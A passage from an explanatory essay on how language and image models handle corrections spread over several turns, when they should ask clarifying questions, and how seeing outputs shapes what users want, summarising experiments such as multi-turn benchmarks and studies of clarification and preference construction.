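The writer should therefore probably set the fox's viewpoint by typing "seen from behind", three words that rule out most of the wrong pictures. The loneliness is better suited to choosing between pictures. She could start from a fox she likes, pick the loneliest of three versions and repeat the process with that one, as long as each round includes a version that looks a little lonelier than her last pick.

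## What models do with corrections spread over several turns

Instead of picking among pictures, the writer could talk to the system and correct one thing at a time. This is convenient because each mistake is in front of her when she describes it. But the model receives each correction together with its own earlier replies. If *u* stands for a user's message and *a* for a reply, the condition for the third reply is

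*c* = (*u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, *u*₃).

If the first message leaves something open, *a*₁ contains a guess about it, and that guess stays in the context after the user corrects it. The guess is partly random, so one bad draw can affect every later reply.

Most experiments on this problem use text, because it is easy to score tasks that have a right answer.

### Splitting an instruction into pieces

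In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split each of about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into short pieces that together contain the same information. The first piece gives the general goal, and each later piece adds a detail. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

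For most tasks, the language model GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fit the conversation best. If the tested model asked about a detail, the simulated user could answer with the relevant piece. The tested model was not told that more details would follow. Its score was that of its best answer in the conversation, so it had several chances, but it had only one when the whole instruction came at once.

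Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each condition, a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 97.3 out of 100 on database queries when it got the whole instruction at once and 43.8 when it got the instruction in pieces.

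To check whether splitting an instruction loses information or makes it harder to understand, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models' scores were 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so the pieces contain nearly everything a model needs. By the end of a failed conversation, the user had stated the whole request, so an incomplete request did not cause the failure.

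In a smaller test, two pieces were enough to cause a large drop. Translation didn't suffer when the sentences arrived in batches, but a new batch leaves the earlier translations intact. Corrections are usually more like a new requirement for a program, which may change all of it.

### A worked example

In one of the math problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Someone who reads all this at once can work out that 8 melt per hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

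In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the details one at a time, and may mention the melting last. Until then, the obvious answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours.

Suppose the model gives that answer, learns about the melting, and repairs the answer instead of starting again. In 3 hours, 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This total is too low because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours. The model would have to repeat the repair forever (3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …) to arrive at 5 hours.

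This mistake is hypothetical, but it shows how a model can take every fact into account and still reply incorrectly because it builds on an answer it gave too early.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, so they could compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. They define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell from 83 to 71 on its good runs, but from 70 to 20 on its bad ones.

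On a pass-or-fail task, a model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 for that problem. If its success rate falls from ten in ten to six in ten, the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result shows that the failures are spread over many instructions, most of which the model can sometimes solve when they are given in pieces, but not that models have a separate defect of being erratic. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may well succeed if she has the same conversation again.

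Minimizing the randomness of sampling doesn't solve the problem of unreliability in conversations. With that setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 when it received the complete instruction, but about 30 in conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can change everything after it.

### Premature answers

In the code and math conversations, models scored an average of 30.9 when they gave their first complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think models that answer early fill gaps in the instructions with assumptions, which then carry over into later answers. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, which suggests they contained leftover material from earlier attempts.

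Models also unevenly used what users had told them. In summaries from the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents the user had just supplied, and only 8% were to documents from the second turn.

The logs alone can't show that answering early causes the failures, because the problems that models answer early may be harder for other reasons. A better test changes the model's earlier replies and keeps the user's messages the same.

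In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations from five models, replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Commands to other software improved a lot, but programs got worse, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains useful work as well as wrong guesses.

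Regenerating the last reply also produces a new random sample, so some of the rescues must be due to luck. To check this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B and regenerated the last reply both with and without the earlier replies. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 35.8 points more than regenerating alone. These conversations had been chosen largely because they went badly, so the figure doesn't apply to conversations in general, but it shows that earlier replies can make the last one much worse.

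Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement helped. But they had about six chances per conversation, so luck raises this figure, as it does when someone picks the best of six pictures. In the comparison with plain regeneration, 57 of 219 replacements helped and 35 did harm.

The problem also occurs in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug. A language model judged 14.3% of 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in real users' conversations to be contaminated by earlier replies. The most common form was continuing with the earlier content or approach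 despite the user's new instructions.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the contamination disappeared from every case they retested. This suggests that the length of the conversation didn't cause it. But the test partly guaranteed this result, since a model can't reuse code that is no longer there. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), which measured accuracy on questions about videos, deleting earlier replies improved all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

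### Repeating, restarting and consolidating

Laban and colleagues tried several remedies on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In one, the user repeated all earlier pieces with each new piece. In another, the user waited until the end, then told the model its answers had been wrong and listed all the pieces again.

| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
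| All pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Telling GPT-4o in advance that it could ask for clarification raised its score by only about one point.

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the full list of pieces came at the end of a conversation than when the same list started a new one. The last message contained the user's complete request in both cases, so the earlier turns caused the drop.

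The same figures give a rough idea of how much restarting helps. About 41% of GPT-4o's conversations failed, and a full list at the end rescued about 43% of those. To reach 90.9 overall, a new conversation with the same list would have to solve at least 78% of the problems that failed. This is why Laban and colleagues advise users who aren't making progress to start a new conversation with everything in one message, which they can get by asking the model to consolidate what they have said so far.

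They didn't test that procedure, though. The list in their experiment came from the original pieces, whereas a model's summary of a bad conversation could include its own wrong guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They had a second model read the conversation and rewrite the user's messages as one complete request, then gave the tested model only that request. GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5 to 72.6, recovering more than half of what it had lost. The rewriting model had help from rules drawn from a few earlier failures on the same kinds of task, including one to ignore information that came only from the AI's replies.

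Ordinary summaries and a memory tool hardly improved GPT-4o-mini's results, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Restarting is less attractive for the writer with the fox, because she would probably lose the armchair unless she fed the old picture back in, along with any mistakes in it.

### The drop in newer models

The drop persists in models from 2026. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment, all five of their models did worse when instructions came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 13.7 points, followed by Grok 4.5 at 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models also did worse over several turns in tests where they could look up documents, and that the models with the highest scores didn't necessarily have the smallest drops.

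The size of the drop varies widely between experiments. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fell from above 90 to 48.5, below the score of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in the same conversations. Liu and colleagues left out captions and summaries and presented the pieces in a more natural order, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. The original 39% is an average over older models and particular tasks, so a current chatbot may lose more or less.

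### Simulated users and real ones

Liu and colleagues blame much of the drop on the simulated user, who is unusually passive. After a wrong answer, this user typically just supplies the next piece of information, which the model could reasonably treat as approval. A person who was told that Jay needs 3 hours would be more likely to object that the snowballs are melting, which gives the model the missing information and indicates that its answer is wrong. Laban and colleagues noticed that their simulated user rarely made such objections.

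They still think the experiment probably understates the problem, because their simulated user always has a clear goal, reveals all of it by the end, and never misunderstands anything or gives up in frustration. Both arguments are plausible, and only an experiment with real users could show which effect is larger.

Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger or better-trained models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That may be true early in a conversation, but by the end the simulated user has supplied every piece, and the single-message control shows that the pieces are enough. A better model could therefore do much better with the same messages.

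Real conversations are also structured differently from simulated ones. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages could stand on their own, so many of them aren't corrections. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of questions from real patients, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. But follow-up questions may simply be harder, and this comparison doesn't include the same questions asked in a single message.

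### Users who change their minds

In these experiments, the user adds details but doesn't take anything back. But the writer might ask for a forest, replace it with a study, and then decide she doesn't want a background. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called IntentFlux for conversations like this.

IntentFlux starts from a task with a known way of grading the answer. A simulated user then adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until those that remain match the original task. For example, the user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if still following it would change the grade.

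Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks. Their main measure, the *intent-drift gap*, is the share of tasks a model gets fully right when the final request comes in one message, minus the share it gets right when the user reaches that request by changing their mind over several turns. The gap was between 19 and 30 percentage points with the fewest changes, and between 34 and 45 with the most.

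| Model | Final request in one message | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |

The scores for a single message look low partly because 42 of the tasks are captions and summaries, which probably seldom earn full marks.

In a control for conversation length, the simulated user gave the final request at the start and then sent neutral messages until the conversation was as long as those with changes of mind. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 73.4, compared with 77.8 for a single message and 46.9 after changes of mind. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss.

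But in the control, the user neither changes her mind nor reveals the request bit by bit. Some of the gap may therefore be the same drop that occurs when an instruction comes in pieces. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need conversations in which the user reveals the final requirements gradually but never revises them.

The hardest version is rather extreme. It allows up to five discarded alternatives for each requirement, and conversations in a related set of tasks averaged 37 turns. Few people change their minds that often. The version with the fewest changes is more realistic, and the models still did much worse in it.

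Zhang and colleagues then added a program that keeps an up-to-date list of the user's requirements and gives the model that list before it answers. This raised one model's average score from 36.7 to 46.7. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 54.9, far below the 77.8 for a single message. The old conversation remained in the context, so a correct and complete statement of what the user wanted again wasn't enough.

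The simulated users changed their minds according to a plan. Real users often change theirs because of something they saw in an output, and these experiments don't capture that.

### Unrequested changes during repeated edits

Starting a new conversation removes the old replies, but the document or picture the user is working on still contains any errors the model introduced. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how these errors build up. They gave models real documents from 52 fields and asked for edits that a second instruction could undo, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. In one example, the model splits an organization's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back together in date order.

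Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could carry over only through the document. After twenty edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Most edits did little harm, and a few serious failures caused about 80% of the total damage. Spread evenly, the damage would have been about 1.4% per edit, which a user could easily overlook.

Most models handled Python code almost perfectly but damaged prose and unusual formats more. Newer models also did much better than older ones. After twenty edits, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months after that version of GPT-4o, preserved 71.5%.

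The 25% includes failures to make the requested edit as well as unrequested changes. For example, if a model converts an amount to euros incorrectly, the amount will still be wrong when the model converts it back. Many of the edits also reorganized the whole document, and smaller edits seem to be safer. *WordEval* (2026) describes a test of single edits to Word files in which Anthropic's Opus 5 produced 59 incorrect documents. Only about five had a change in the wrong place or one that nobody had asked for. In most of the others, the model made the requested change incorrectly, such as by choosing the wrong style of shadow.

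Models did much worse with pictures than with text. Laban and colleagues tried nine image models on a small set of editing tasks. None scored above 65% for preservation after two edits, and even the best scored only about 30% after twenty. If the writer asks the model to turn the fox around, then checks only the fox, she may not notice until several edits later that the lamp has also changed.

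## When the system asks, guesses or rewrites

Some failures in those conversations began with a wrong guess that a question could have prevented. But the fox writer's first prompt left so much open that she would have given up long before the lampshade came up if the system had asked about everything.

### Horvitz's threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) used decision theory to work out when a program should ask the user. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft research project that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

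Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal the program has guessed. The expected utility of acting is

*EU*(act) = *p* · *u*(act, right) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, wrong),

where "right" means that the guess is correct. The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form:

*EU*(nothing) = *p* · *u*(nothing, right) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(nothing, wrong).

Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action, *u*(act, right) − *u*(nothing, right), and let *L* be the harm of an unwanted one, *u*(nothing, wrong) − *u*(act, wrong). The two expected utilities are equal when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so the program should act if *p* is greater than

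*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is one half. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted calendar window is then more annoying.

Besides acting on its guess or doing nothing, the program can ask the user. Asking is usually better than acting on a wrong guess and worse than acting on a right one, since a right guess makes the question unnecessary. This typically gives two thresholds for the program's confidence in its guess. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

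Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles follow the same reasoning. For example, a program should make its bad guesses easy to dismiss and do less when a guess is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

Someone who types a prompt wants something, so a generative model rarely has reason to do nothing. Suppose a right output is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and asking first 0.6 (say, 1 for a right output minus 0.4 for the trouble of answering). If the system has probability *p* of being right, acting at once is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 0.6 only when *p* is above 0.8. With these values, the system should ask unless it is more than 80% sure.

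This rule gives the best results on average, but not for everyone. If nine out of ten people who request a picture of a fox reading are happy to see its face, *p* is 0.9 and the system should draw the face without asking. The writer who wanted to see the fox from behind then gets the wrong picture, even though the system is working as it should. People with unusual wishes have the most reason to state them without being asked, but the writer didn't know that hers was unusual.

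### Choosing a question

A system also has to choose what to ask. One approach is to pick the question that most reduces its uncertainty about what the user wants. But the lampshade could have any of a thousand patterns, so asking which one would remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the picture for a user who doesn't care about the pattern.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead estimates how much a question would improve the result. The system lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer under each, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's effort. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about equally correct answers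 but, with GPT-5.4-mini, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, so the system has yet to deal with people who misread a question or answer a different one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also considered users who can correct a wrong answer afterwards. In the illustration above, suppose a correction lowers the value to the user by 0.4, the same as answering a question. Acting at once is then worth 1 − 0.4(1 − *p*), which is never less than 0.6, so the system has no reason to ask. This is a good argument for showing a quick draft of a picture instead of asking about it. The argument is less convincing for long conversations, where a premature answer can spoil later ones even after the user corrects it. It also assumes that the user notices the mistake.

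### Tuning a system to acceptance

Suppose users notice only a fraction *d* of wrong outputs, and the developer counts the others as 0 instead of −1 because nobody complains. Acting at once now appears to be worth *p* − *d*(1 − *p*), and the threshold becomes

(0.6 + *d*) / (1 + *d*).

To score best, the system should stop asking once it is 80% sure if users notice every mistake, 73% sure if they notice half, and 60% sure if they notice none. In the last case, a system tuned to these scores would stop asking too early, because its users would be better off if it kept asking until it was 80% sure. If the developer counts every accepted output as a success, worth 1, and users notice no mistakes, the system would score best by never asking.

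Training can discourage questions even when users notice every mistake. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that common training methods mainly reward a model for its next reply. In one of their examples, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One possible reply is a faulty program based on several wrong assumptions, and another is a question about which tools the user has in mind. A reward based only on whether the reply solves the task is zero for both. A reward for apparent helpfulness is higher for the faulty program, because the program looks more complete.

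### Interviewing the user

Asking people questions can reveal more about what they want than asking them to write it down. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. All 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from their interviews or paragraphs.

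The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also rewarded speed. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every comparison, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

For email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may be noise, but some participants had described their preferences incorrectly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu, which a model following the written instructions exactly would have rejected.

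A question can also create a preference. If the system asks whether the fox should wear spectacles, the user may start to want them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested for this by comparing the later judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no systematic difference. But they compared the share of each group that answered yes to each case, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. The groups, of 20 to 30 people, were also too small to reveal a modest shift. And people's views about stealing bread may be firmer than their views about a picture that doesn't exist yet.

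### Coding agents that ask first

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps AI systems that build software. It adapted 100 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then had to build the software without further help, and succeeded only if the result passed every test.

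In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from software bug reports and had one model write questions, which a simulated user answered from the full report. A second model then tried to fix the bug.

| Experiment and source of the questions | Success without questions | With questions | With the complete request | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
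| Li, Wang and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues: GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues: small model trained to ask | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |

Asking questions closed between half and three quarters of the gap. The Upwork tasks probably exaggerate the benefit, because the tests require the software to start in a particular way and use particular input and output formats. An agent that can't ask may build something sensible and still fail because it guessed a format wrong. The simulated client also knew every requirement, and another model checked its replies for accuracy before the agent saw them.

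An agent can misunderstand even a correct reply. In a separate run, agents had to explain the requirements they had learned about, and they wrongly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of those the client had fully disclosed. Each task has about five requirements, so if an agent had an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each one, about 23% of tasks would contain at least one misunderstanding.

### Questions users can't answer

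Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, success leveled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. Someone who reports a bug can usually paste in an error message, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal parts run. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about something that the full report included and the shortened one left out.

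The small model matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. Its training rewarded questions that users could answer and that asked for the most useful kinds of information, so 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% without any questions.

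The full bug report is only a rough guide to what a user knows. A real user might know less than it contains, or be able to run a command and find out more. With pictures, the user often hasn't decided yet. If the system asks the writer what focal length she wants, she can't answer, but she could easily choose between a close view of the fox and a view of the whole room.

### Confirming examples and tests

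A system can show the user an example and ask whether it is right, instead of asking about a rule in the abstract. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, did this with short programs. Suppose a user wants a program that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Some of the programs a model writes also accept three runs, so the system asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user says no, the system discards every program that accepts that string. It prioritizes examples that split the remaining programs as evenly as possible, so that either answer eliminates many of them.

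Fifteen programmers each tried three versions of the system on three different tasks. In the control version, they saw five programs at once, which in effect let them compare different interpretations of the request. In the second, they first said whether two tests were right. In the third, they saw only the tests' inputs and supplied the correct outputs themselves.

| Version | Correct final answers | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
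|---|---|---|---|
| Compare five programs | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Confirm or reject tests first | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supply the tests' outputs first | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

Confirming tests more than doubled the share of correct answers and reduced the reported workload. Neither the differences in time nor the improvement in correctness from supplying outputs was statistically significant.

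Shortening the list can't fully explain how the tests helped. A participant who judged both tests correctly still had three or four programs to choose from, so a random pick would have been right 25% to 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the original five. The tests may also have shown participants what to look for. Some people in the control condition wrote their own tests, but none exposed the bug.

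The experimenters chose tests that were sure to eliminate at least one program, and a real system won't always have such tests. A larger trial used two standard collections of programming problems. Within five questions, the share of problems that the system's first-choice program solved rose by an average of 46 percentage points, but the simulated user who answered the questions never made a mistake.

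Real users sometimes answer the system's questions wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from zero. Every participant correctly agreed when the system showed the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0, but half wrote 3 when they had to supply the answer themselves. The system then discarded the correct program, and no later choice could bring it back. Participants found it easier to recognize a right answer than to produce one, but Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might not have objected if the system had proposed 3.

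The same idea could work for pictures. When the viewpoint is unclear, a system could show two rough pictures of a fox, one from the front and one from behind. Unlike the usual variations offered to users, these would differ mainly in the detail the system needs to settle.

### Suggestions and longer conversations

A system can also propose a fuller prompt and let the user edit it. She can then delete unwanted details, such as spectacles, before the system generates the image, which she can't do when the rewriting is hidden. But she can judge only what is in the suggestion, so she may approve a careful description that still doesn't mention the viewpoint.

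Wu and colleagues trained a model to mix questions with suggestions. During training, a second language model simulates a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reward depends on how well the conversation serves that goal, how much the user has to read and write, and how engaging the exchange is. The model can therefore be rewarded for asking a question that leads to a better answer later.

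They then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and took 10.4% less time. They also finished 15.6% faster than those who used the model with instructions to ask questions. One participant described that model as asking "the same questions over and over."

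Participants rated their own documents, so the study shows that they liked the results better, but not whether the documents were closer to what they had first intended. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of." The model may have uncovered wishes the participant already had, or supplied new ones.

A separate test on ambiguous and clear questions shows how the training affected the model's judgment about when to ask.

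| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Original small model | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Trained small model | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The trained model asked much more often than GPT-4o in both cases. *d′*, a standard measure from signal detection theory, measures how well a model tells the two cases apart, regardless of how readily it asks in general. It is 0.32 for the original model, 0.66 for the trained one and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Training therefore made the small model about as good as GPT-4o at recognizing ambiguity, but with a much lower threshold for asking. *CLEAT* (2026) likewise reports that systems which ask equally often about vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed.

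### How questions affect checking

Answering a system's questions can make users less careful with the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or installing a smart lock. For each plan, half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a plan might let the user install the lock herself, as she preferred, but have it arrive in two weeks when she needed it within one.

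People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60% of plans unchanged, while the others accepted 46%. They also accepted more of the faulty plans, 52% compared with 39%. They felt better understood and more satisfied.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because people who were asked questions got plans that suited them better, while the others got options chosen at random. But the better fit doesn't easily explain why people overlooked more mistakes in the parts of a plan that the questions had covered. Participants pointed out a mistake 23% of the time in those parts, compared with 37% in the part that no question had covered. A user who has just discussed the installation with the assistant may assume that the assistant has taken care of it.

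This complicates the argument that tuning a system for user acceptance makes it ask too few questions. If questions make users more likely to accept even faulty outputs, the system could learn to ask more of them, including questions that do little except make users feel understood.

### What current assistants do

Zheng and colleagues note that assistants are beginning to ask more questions before they answer. How often they ask still depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 work sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. GPT-5.2's questions were usually specific, such as whether "Q1" meant the first quarter of the financial or the calendar year, while Claude's were broader. For both models, the median first question came halfway through the task, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work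 based on a wrong assumption.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions with reasoning effort set above "low", and other reasoning models behaved similarly. The models apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to what they had assumed the user meant.

Usage data from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, look more favorable. During complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the data don't show how many necessary questions it failed to ask, and users who let it work unsupervised have little chance to interrupt.

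*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, counts both missed and unnecessary questions. Its coding tasks contain gaps and contradictions that appear only as the work proceeds. Leading agents that could solve the tasks with complete information did far worse without it. Some failed to detect that anything was missing, some detected their uncertainty but made the error anyway, and others asked for help too vaguely to get a useful answer. Training a mid-sized model on a score that penalized both missed and unnecessary questions improved its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

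The newest models may behave differently. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the Upwork experiment, completing 67% of the jobs, but every agent was told to clarify the important details first. The experiment therefore shows how well these models can ask questions when told to, but doesn't measure how often they would ask a user who just typed a request.

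## How seeing outputs changes what users want

The simulated clients in the coding experiments knew all their requirements before an agent asked its first question, but real users often don't. The fox writer had no opinion about armchairs until the model drew one, and she didn't know whether the view from behind mattered more than a visible book until she saw a picture and had to choose.

To steer a model's outputs, a user needs a goal. If she forms part of that goal only while revising prompts and seeing the results, some revisions help her work out what she wants rather than convey what she already wanted. But the same process could also leave her wanting whatever the model happened to show her.

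### Preferences built while choosing

Long before generative models existed, psychologists doubted that people have fully formed preferences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Slovic quotes a joke about three baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The research mostly supports the third umpire's view, which applied to preferences means that they don't exist until people are asked for them.

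In one of the best-known experiments, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer one offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot.

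People who keep answering this way can lose money without gambling. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot but prices the safer bet at 9 chips and the long shot at 16. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 16 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for 9. She now has 7 fewer chips and no bets, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but got the same result. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The refinement loop has repetition and feedback, but no penalty for inconsistency.

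Reversals probably happen because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money at stake. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The way a system asks for feedback might affect users similarly, though this is a guess because the experiments used bets. Someone who scores pictures one at a time could favor a different fox than someone who compares them side by side, and a slider marked "cozy" could make coziness seem more important.

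The gamblers presumably all wanted more chips, so their preferences weren't arbitrary, but they had trouble weighing the chance of winning against the size of the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, which has the same title as the article, describes people building preferences from whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray". The writer's wish to see the fox from behind was probably firm from the start, but her views on furniture were open to suggestion.

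Outputs could supply such cues by bringing some considerations to mind and not others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to the human ratings that developers use to train AI. It draws on a theory of political opinion which holds that people have many considerations about a topic and answer according to whichever come to mind at the time.

Preferences can also shift while someone is making a decision. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 28 students rated features of jobs, such as a short commute, before they knew of any offers. They then chose between two imaginary jobs, one with better pay and more vacation, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. When they rated the features again, their ratings had moved in favor of the job they had chosen. The average importance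 of the features that counted against that job fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

Earlier experiments showed that most of this shift happens before the decision, so people aren't merely justifying a choice they have already made. Similarly, as the writer warms to the picture with the armchair, the wrong viewpoint may start to seem less important to her.

### Learning by making

Designers often treat changes in what they want as part of the job. In what the philosopher Donald Schön called *reflection-in-action*, a designer sketches something, notices consequences she hadn't intended, and changes the plan. On this view, she finds out what she wants by revising, so asking her for a complete description beforehand would be a mistake.

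But generative models differ from a designer's usual materials. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical discovery with AI, points out that traditional materials are static or predictable, whereas an AI system is opaque, partly random and directed at a goal. Unlike a pencil, a generative model can add an object the designer didn't ask for, such as an armchair.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives a formal model of how intent grows in conversation. Let *I*ₜ be the user's requirements at turn *t*. Then

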